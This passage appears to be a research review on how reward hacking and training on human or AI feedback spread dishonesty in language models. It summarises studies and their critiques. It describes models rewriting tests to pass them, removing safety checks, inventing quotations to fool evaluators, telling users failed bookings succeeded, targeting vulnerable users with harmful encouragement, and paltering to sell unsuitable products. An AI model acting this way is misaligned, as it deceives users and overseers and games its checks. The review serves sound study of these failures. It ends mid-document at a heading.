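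The steering results are causal evidence that favours the character account, but the features did not all produce the same character. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend crime more often without making its factual answers less accurate. A feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors, so malice and falsehood may spread separately.

An appendix to the paper is more relevant to drift because it covers reward hacking. The team fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples of cheating at programming tests by changing them, skipping them or writing in the expected results. They also studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, under a grader that missed changes to the tests. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time. They compared these with a GPT-4o model trained on honest solutions and an o3-mini model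 that was trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

All of these models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. That measure counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a model can pass it and still be dishonest. The team therefore ran three more tests:

- whether a model confidently answered questions that required a tool it did not have;
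- whether it removed safety checks that stood in the way of an assigned goal;
- whether it made up facts about events after its training data ended.

Both cheating models did worse than their comparison models on every test, except that o3-mini did not make up more facts. During reinforcement learning, o3-mini's deception about tools increased under the weak grader and decreased under the strict one.

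Comparing a weak and a strict grader on the same tasks is the kind of test needed to show widening, and here the result supports it. The team calls the work preliminary, though, and each of the three accounts can explain the result. A model that seeks approval would bluff about a missing tool, and so would a dishonest character. A habit of reporting success on programming tasks might also carry over to similar requests. Steering with the toxic persona feature did not increase deception about tools, but steering with a feature that responds to conversations in which one character deceives another did. If these models had taken on a character, it was therefore more deceitful than malicious.

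### Later tests of the character account

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Only about a fifth of the features they chose for steering caused misalignment, but features picked at random almost never did. They then searched a million web documents for passages that activated the features that caused misalignment, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these passages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Perhaps the model has to give the villain's answers itself rather than just read about villains, although the style of machine-written text could also explain the difference.

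Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious, then extracted directions from the differences in the model's internal activity. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have prevented the initial learning rather than its spread.

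The most direct challenge comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. Li and colleagues measured how close each of 822 test prompts lay to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the data, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no such relationship with distance on average. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment.

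This rules out a villainous character that behaves the same everywhere. It is weaker evidence against other versions of the character account, because a model might well show a newly learned character most readily on prompts like those it learned from. The comparison with evil instructions is also shaky, because the near-zero average combines correlations that ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

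In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, grouped by how wrong the answers were. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and over 60% of the time after training on the most absurd ones. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

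In a second experiment, the researchers generated two sets of training answers for each of 12 false claims. For one set, they told the model to assert the claim without ever admitting that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. For 11 of the 12 claims, the answers based on the described world caused less misalignment. Models also became less misaligned the more fully they came to believe the claim.

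This fits the character account, because a speaker who knowingly states a falsehood reveals more about himself than one who is mistaken. It also means that the distinction between dishonesty and error affects how the effects of training spread. The result supports the drift hypothesis in that training a model to say what it does not believe can make it misbehave elsewhere, even when the content is harmless. It also counts against the hypothesis, because small departures from the truth had little effect. The experiments did not test whether mild dishonesty has a larger effect when training rewards it for much longer.

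*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the explanations based on character and context. The researchers trained 120 models to show one of four behaviours, including sycophancy and reward hacking, under one of 15 opening instructions. The behaviour tended to appear under other instructions too if the training instruction left the model's internal state close to that of its default assistant persona, but tended to stay limited to the training instruction if that instruction called up a more distant persona. The correlation between this distance and how narrowly the behaviour was limited was 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other.

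They also changed the distance directly by teaching a model, before the main training, to respond to a "playful" instruction as it would by default. Sycophancy learned under that instruction had been 26 percentage points more common there than under other instructions, but this step reduced the gap to about 6 points. The gap for reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to roughly zero. Matching the playful persona to other, non-default personas also reduced the gaps, though by less. These experiments tracked the same behaviour across instructions, so they show how far an exploit can spread but not whether it turns into a new kind of dishonesty. They do suggest that an exploit learned in the model's ordinary assistant role, where developers do much of their training, is more likely to spread than one learned in a special role.

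### What each account predicts

The explanations imply different things about how soon other behaviour changes, how much the wording of the training prompts matters, and how the model behaves on prompts unlike those in training.

| | Aim of pleasing the grader | Inferred character | Context-bound habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of onset | Late, since a single trick is enough until training covers several kinds of judge | Soon after the exploit becomes common, and faster for shocking exploits than for mild ones | Immediate on prompts like those in training, slow or absent elsewhere |
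| Description of the exploit | Little effect as long as the scores stay the same | Large effect, since an exploit that the user requested reveals little about character | The description becomes a cue, and the behaviour returns when a prompt resembles it |
| Unfamiliar prompts | Dishonest where the model expects approval, honest where it expects a judge to notice | Dishonest even where lying earns nothing | Mostly normal, unless the prompt contains cues from training |

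Speed is the hardest of these to test, because the result depends on how it is measured. Nadaf found that the first update on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than an update on the same code with an educational purpose. That fits the idea that the model makes an inference about character early in training. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both updates shared, and after 375 steps the models trained on educational code gave more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than those trained on insecure code (1.8–5.2%).

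The effect of how an exploit is described is easier to measure, but the results can mislead. Betley's educational control seemed to clearly support the character account, and it is one reason developers now try prompts that change how a model understands an exploit. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and worded the test questions like classroom requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. A drop in misalignment under plain prompts therefore doesn't show whether the exploit revealed nothing about character or the misalignment became tied to a cue. The grader account complicates the test further. If the prompt asks for the exploit, following instructions earns the same score, so training is less likely to produce a separate aim of pleasing the grader.

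Unfamiliar prompts offer the clearest test of what the model has learned, provided the experiment also varies whether the model expects the judge to check its answer. Suppose training has rewarded overclaiming about health, and the model must now report a program's result in a setting unlike its training. If it lies only when it believes nobody will check, it is probably seeking approval. If it lies even when it knows the judge will rerun the program and penalise a false report, a dishonest character is the better explanation. If it reports honestly in both cases but lies when the prompt resembles a health question, it has learned a habit tied to context. Several of these explanations could be true of the same model, since it might have a character that seeks approval and appears only in some contexts.

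## The experiment on misleading human evaluators and its re-examination

All three accounts of how dishonesty spreads start from an exploit that training has already rewarded. They do not establish whether ordinary RLHF produces exploits that work on people, not just on a reward model. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by paying people to check answers a model gave before and after RLHF. They found that training made the model more convincing but hardly more correct.

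They called the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended". Earlier studies had induced misleading behaviour on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive or by training it on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether such behaviour would also appear in standard training. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Three other researchers have since found faults in its code that cast doubt on whether the training was standard.

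### Two tasks and three training scores

The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used programming problems from the APPS dataset. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Because both tasks have known right answers, the researchers could measure true quality separately from human approval.

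The models were small even for 2024: Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. After supervised fine-tuning on each task, the researchers trained them with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on one of three scores:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's verdicts on about 8,500 answers with arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model, which had learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one.
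- For programming, an automatic score of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 if it didn't.

The automatic score, based on two easy tests, was meant to imitate a human evaluator. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average. The score correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The verdicts correlated less closely with whether programs actually worked (0.49).

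### The evaluators

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork and gave each ten practice arguments to judge. They dropped those who did very badly, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Some of those they dropped had submitted work that looked like ChatGPT's.

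Reading evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. A 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, so they could only skim or search it. Programming evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for each correct reading verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one. For each programming verdict, they earned $9 if they were right and fully confident, $4 if they were right with 75% confidence, $2 if they were unsure or were wrong with 75% confidence, and $1 if they were wrong and fully confident.

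The pay scheme for the programming task rewards evaluators for overstating their confidence. An evaluator who thinks a program has an even chance of working can expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability. But evaluators were paid on the same terms for both versions of the model, so the pay cannot easily explain a difference between them.

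### Approval without correctness

The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but the human evaluators' verdicts changed a good deal.

| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
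| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Their sample includes about 100 such questions in each setting.

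In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Training had made both the model's right and wrong answers harder to judge. Errors rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0. Approving more wrong answers would have raised both equally, so evaluators must also have rejected more right answers, which raises errors but lowers approval. If correctness stayed the same, these extra rejections came to about 5% of all answers.

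Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators could have produced the result. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third. The last figure comes from only ten people, and the programming result was borderline significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators had not become lazier either. Those doing the reading task used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and those doing the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

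The most useful check was a control that used true correctness as the training score. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the flawed scores. In the reading task, this model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. This suggests that the flawed judge, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the persuasion.

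### How the trained models convinced people

In the reading task, the trained model was better at inventing evidence. One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The starting model defended the wrong option with a loose general argument. The trained model defended it with what looked like quotations from the passage, including one about a study that put the gain to the British economy at $1.7 billion a year. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments stayed consistent, while the starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

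On the programming task, an evaluator wrote three to five tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of them, whereas those from the starting model typically failed the first. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, and an evaluator could easily find its error because the code was neatly divided into functions. The trained model's program passed only 27%, but its code was so tangled that the evaluator relied on testing, and it passed every test the evaluator tried. Across the wrong programs, training reduced the number of helper functions, made the code more complex, and reduced the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

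These descriptions come from evaluators' comments and selected cases. Apart from the measures of code complexity, they don't establish how common each tactic was.

### A probe that found nothing

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Earlier work at Anthropic had produced a simple probe that compares a model's activity on two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it isn't, and treats the difference as a direction that separates true from false. The probe had been used to spot flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appears in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound program, it ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. On the RLHF-trained model, even an improved version of the probe did little better than chance.

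The probe's failure shows that success against deliberately trained deception is a poor guide to other cases, but it does not show that the model was concealing something that the probe missed. A sleeper agent has learned when to write bad code, so its internal activity may well differ when it does so. A model that has learned to write plausible programs may be unable to tell which of them are wrong, in which case a probe has nothing to find. Such a model may still be dishonest, but it is bluffing rather than hiding a known truth.

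### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, initially set out to extend the experiment to AI feedback. They reran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and reproduced the published pattern, in which the training score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's own model answered B in 88.5% of cases before any reinforcement learning.

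The apparent reason was in the code, which cut every passage to 482 tokens before the policy saw it. That is about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can read 4,096 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set no longer contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for this task because it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text.

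The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The policy, which mostly had to guess, was therefore learning from a judge that could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues call both problems major bugs and argue that each would inflate the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

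The truncation made honest progress difficult, but perhaps not impossible. Correctness rose in the control with the perfect judge, so if that run used the same shortened passages, the policy was able to learn something from them.

The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which removed part of the text in roughly 30–35% of cases, and limited each program to the same length. The limit on programs encourages dense code whether or not dense code fools anyone. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this may account for some of the loss of readability, though they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result.

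### Training with the full passage

They then repaired the reading experiment, again using the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. The full passages were too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer, and they described a quotation checker that marked whether each quoted line appeared in the passage.

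Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The training score rose along with accuracy, so the reward hacking disappeared. The trained model also used both letters fairly evenly. The training curve in the appendix runs from 36% to 70%. It probably starts below 50%, even though the questions had two options, because some answers ran out of space before reaching a choice.

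Three things had changed at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that undoes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and hid the passage from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference between a model that learned the task and one that didn't.

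However, the reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues had defined as a rising score with falling accuracy, did not return. Accuracy no longer fell with the new model and prompts, even though the policy and the judge were as poorly informed as in the original. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have prevented the fall, but the researchers did not have the computing budget to find out which, since each run with long passages took eight high-end processors about three days.

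This result weakens their own claim that the reward hacking in the original simulation was entirely due to the missing text, because the hacking did not return when the same gaps were restored. A more defensible conclusion is that the original result was fragile, since it disappeared after changes unrelated to how much of the passage anyone could see.

Their definition is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues were studying. If a model's score rises while its accuracy stays at chance, the ablation doesn't count this as reward hacking, yet it could be exactly what Wen and colleagues had in mind, since approval rises without any gain in correctness. The ablation also used no human evaluators, so it couldn't show whether the model had become more misleading.

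### The reply on intention and realism

When Chandna and colleagues posted their review online in December 2025, they included a reply from the original researchers, Wen and colleagues. On intention, Wen and colleagues argue that they never told the model to deceive, never trained it on deceptive examples and never rewarded deception as such. They write that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design because the experiment was a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. Any reward model learned from human preferences can be exploited, and in their view using one doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. They add that intention is a matter of degree and that people may reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

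On realism, they say truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies, unlike the leading laboratories, cannot afford to train on long texts. They left the passage out of the task-specific reward model's input to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and they cite earlier studies in which judges also lacked the full text.

The argument about intention is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the published paper very well. In it, Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with an earlier study whose rewards were "designed to be hacked", and described their own methods as standard and innocuous. Readers could not have known how little of the passage the models saw. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it.

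The argument about realism is weaker. The judges in those earlier studies had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The evaluators in this experiment had the passage itself, so even a hurried one could search it for a suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Still, even with the passage and three minutes to check it, evaluators were wrong over 40% of the time before RLHF, when guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues are right that people in a hurry often can't check a long text, though a judge with no text at all is an extreme way to represent them.

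### What survives

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or criticize how the evaluators worked, so the measured result stands. People approved many more wrong answers from these models after training than before. In the reading task, arguments shaped by a judge without the passage also fooled people who had it. An exploit learned from a very poor judge can therefore work on a better-informed one, provided that judge is short of time.

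The claim that standard RLHF has this effect does not hold for the reading task with the general reward model. When both the policy and the reward model had access to the text, training made the policy more accurate. Nobody has rerun the task-specific version, but its reward model also lacked access to the text, both when it was trained on human verdicts and when it scored the policy, so there is little reason to trust its results more. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' own ratings. They question how strong this incentive is when paid annotators give the feedback.

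The programming result is better supported, though less certain than it first appeared. Chandna and colleagues inspected the data and evaluated the starting model but did not retrain it. The original paper described the judge's main weakness openly, and hurried people really do check programs with two easy tests. The length limit could explain why the programs became dense, but it less easily explains why wrong programs passed more of the evaluators' own tests. One would expect that result from rewarding programs for passing easy tests.

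Later experiments with AI judges help explain why the missing text mattered so much. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on those verdicts. When Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. When the model could reason first and started with 76–88% accuracy, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

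A judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. At 50% accuracy the gap can reach 50 points, but at 72% it can't exceed 28. The shortened passages in the original experiment kept the policy's accuracy near chance, which left the most room for persuasion and the least for honest improvement. Zhou also found that when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers instead of 72%.

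A judge can become unreliable even when it has all the relevant information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and its written solution in full. The training score kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from about 73% to 75%, compared with 77% for training on the correct answers. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every case by exploiting the judge's preference for length. These experiments avoid the fault that Chandna and colleagues found, but they involved no people, so they cannot show whether the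 wrong solutions would have convinced a human reader.

Kenton and colleagues followed their judge throughout training, as a claim about drift requires. Wen and colleagues had human verdicts only from before and after RLHF. Comparing these could show that wrong answers had become more convincing, but not whether this happened gradually or whether one tactic led to another. Wen and colleagues also tested each model only on the kind of task it had trained on, so the experiment can't show whether misleading behavior spread to other kinds of task. The comparison also doesn't show escalation from slanted framing to fabrication, because the reading model was already inventing evidence before reinforcement learning began, and training made the inventions more persuasive.

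## Training for user satisfaction

Wen and colleagues paid evaluators to decide whether answers were correct, but chatbot users who press the thumbs-up button aren't asked to do that. Their ratings reflect how the conversation felt, usually before they have acted on the advice. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that a television has the feature they want is pleased when they order it, and may learn the truth only when it arrives.

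*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies have good reasons to train on user ratings, which are free, serve their commercial interests and help a model adapt to each person. But users also reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, which lets a model learn which exploits work on which people. With paid annotators, a model usually knows nothing about the person who will score its answer, so it can only learn exploits that work on annotators in general.

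### Early experiments with simulated users

Williams and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to users played by other language models and trained it over several rounds on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used KTO, a method that doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. In one setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or agreement with their political views. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The simulated users rewarded the extreme answers directly, so the model may not have drifted into them from milder ones.

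In conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Safeguards worked unevenly. Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception from lying about bookings to talking users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty had a similar side effect, since suppressing one exploit made another a better way to earn reward.

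The users in these experiments were simulated, and the results depend on how the researchers told them to react. In one setting, users who took up a harmful habit went on to enjoy it and rated the model more highly, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The concern became less hypothetical in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too sycophantic. Researchers have since studied more ordinary situations, in which users want something reasonable but can't check what the model tells them.

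### A shopping assistant

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop where a customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The assistant sees a list of each product's features, some marked as unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and picked the more satisfying of two conversations. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

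They also measured utility, meaning what the customer actually gained. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1. During training, satisfaction rose while utility fell. With PPO, Llama-2-7B ended with a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Since only failed purchases score below zero, at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product that lacked the feature they needed.

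The same team, Liang, Hu and colleagues, examined these models more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (July 2025). The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. The team took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each. The cheapest product had the required feature in one version and lacked it in another, and the third gave no information about it. They chose the cheapest product because customers would be happiest to hear that it met their needs, which made it the most tempting one to lie about. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed the feature was present.

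| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Both models' claims still depended partly on the facts, since both models claimed the feature more often when it was there. For Llama-3-8B, the statistical association between the facts and the claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

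### The index of indifference

A false claim could come from a mistaken belief, so Liang and colleagues also compared what the model said with what it appeared to believe. They asked it directly whether the product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

index = 1 − |r|, where r = (b₁ − b₀) ÷ s × √(q × (1 − q)).

Here b₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, b₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index of 1 means the two are unrelated.

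Suppose a customer asks about four features, and the model thinks the chances that the product has them are 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%.

| Answers, in that order | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |

In the first row, b₁ is 0.85, b₀ is 0.15, s is about 0.354 and the square root is 0.5, which gives r = 0.99. The consistent liar in the last row gets the same index as the honest seller, because a liar's claims also depend on beliefs. Only the sign of r differs between them. The index is undefined for a seller who says yes to everything, since b₀ is then an average over no statements. This is a drawback, because a model trained to please customers moves towards this behaviour.

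After training, the index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The model claimed many more features that, when asked directly, it rated as unlikely. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

This is fairly good evidence of dishonesty, and Wen and colleagues' experiment provided no comparable evidence. The product list is part of the assistant's instructions, so the direct question mainly tests whether the model can still read the list and answer plainly. However, the question allowed only yes or no, even for unspecified features, and the team accepts that the probabilities of these answers may capture a model's uncertainty poorly. The evidence is strongest when the list shows that the feature is absent. A false yes may be closer to bluffing than to concealing a known fact if the list leaves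 the feature unspecified.

### Paltering and bad purchases

The team used another language model, o3-mini, to check the assistant's replies for four faults: paltering, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric. All four became more common in the shop. The paper reports increases of 57.8% for paltering and 55.6% for unverified claims.

In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The original model named the two products that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. The trained model recommended a $268 cleaner without mentioning that its filter type wasn't listed in the product information. It called the cleaner the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being bagless.

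After training, paltering was also more strongly linked to worse outcomes for customers. In a regression that held the other three faults constant, paltering was associated with customer utility 0.49 points lower before training and 0.89 points lower afterwards. A drop of 0.89 is nearly the difference between buying nothing and buying an unsuitable product. Unverified claims were associated with a drop of about half a point both before and after training. The regression can't prove that paltering caused the bad purchases, but it is consistent with the worry that a literally true reply can mislead more effectively than a false one.

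The labels behind these results are unreliable. In a test on a separate set of scenarios, 1,200 people judged replies, with ten people checking each reply for each fault. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, and was 0.11 for paltering, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI grader matched the majority's verdict on paltering 70% of the time. It matched every verdict on which at least 80% of people agreed, but those were the easy cases. In a second study, people endorsed about 90% of the grader's verdicts, though they had read its reasoning first. The rise in false claims about features is more trustworthy. An AI grader classified those claims too, but it is much easier to tell whether a reply says that a television has 8K resolution than whether it palters.

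The experiment is clear evidence that training intensified dishonesty in two small models. It doesn't show that paltering led to fabrication, because the original Llama-3-8B already made false claims in 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent, and the simulated customer rewarded both faults directly.

### Feedback after the outcome

*RLHS* mainly tested a remedy in which the customer gives feedback only after learning how the purchase turned out. After the customer chooses, a simulator reveals whether the product meets the requirement, and the customer then says which conversation was better. The simulator doesn't see what the assistant said, so the assistant can't improve the reported outcome by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this independence matters more than the simulator's accuracy.

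Delayed feedback greatly reduced the harm. Llama-2-7B's utility after PPO was 0.18, compared with −0.71 under immediate feedback. It was still 0.12 when the small model itself served as the simulator, which supports the argument about independence. Satisfaction was lower, at 0.41 instead of 0.97.

The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant before and after finding out whether their purchase was suitable.

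| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people rated the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a company that collected only immediate satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. The participants chose from fixed questions and read replies generated in advance, but their purchases are better evidence about human decisions than any number of simulated purchases.

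Delayed feedback also misses some failures, because customers learn only about the product they bought. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant said that only the $950 model qualified, although a $770 model did too. The customer got adjustable racks and saw no reason to complain. The purchase scores 0.81 by the researchers' formula, so the loss is small, but this feedback would never reveal it.

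The version trained on delayed feedback is also a useful control for widening, because its training was similar but had a better-informed judge. The team gave general tests to Llama-3-8B after training it only on shopping. On questions about whether an answer was made up, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% with immediate feedback and rose to 58% with delayed feedback. A measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, moved from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and to 0.667 with delayed feedback. The direction fits widening, but the changes are small, and recognising made-up answers tests judgment more than honesty. *Machine Bullshit* also found more of all four faults when the model played other assistants (increases of roughly 8–10%) and answered political questions (4–10%). Many of those assistants were selling or recommending something, so their task was close to the training task.

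### Winning customers, voters and attention

A company might also train a model on results, such as sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the winning versions. A second method also trained them to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

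According to the abstract, a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 188.6% is one model's increase under the second method, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The other model's disinformation fell under the same method, from 7.78% to 5.53%. Misrepresentation in sales rose for both models but stayed below 3%. Qwen's sales hardly improved, although its misrepresentation rose by 40–57% in relative terms, so the false claims can't have won many customers.

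El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar details instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect of competition on honesty therefore depends on what the audience rewards. Real customers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons, but that test measured persuasion rather than accuracy.

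One of the paper's examples gives pitches for a watch case from the original model and two models trained by different methods. The original model's pitch didn't mention the material, the second praised "high-quality materials", and the third said the case was silicone, which the product description doesn't state. The pitches appear to escalate, but the example can't show that vague praise leads to invention, because the last two don't come from successive checkpoints of one model.

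### Training for warmth

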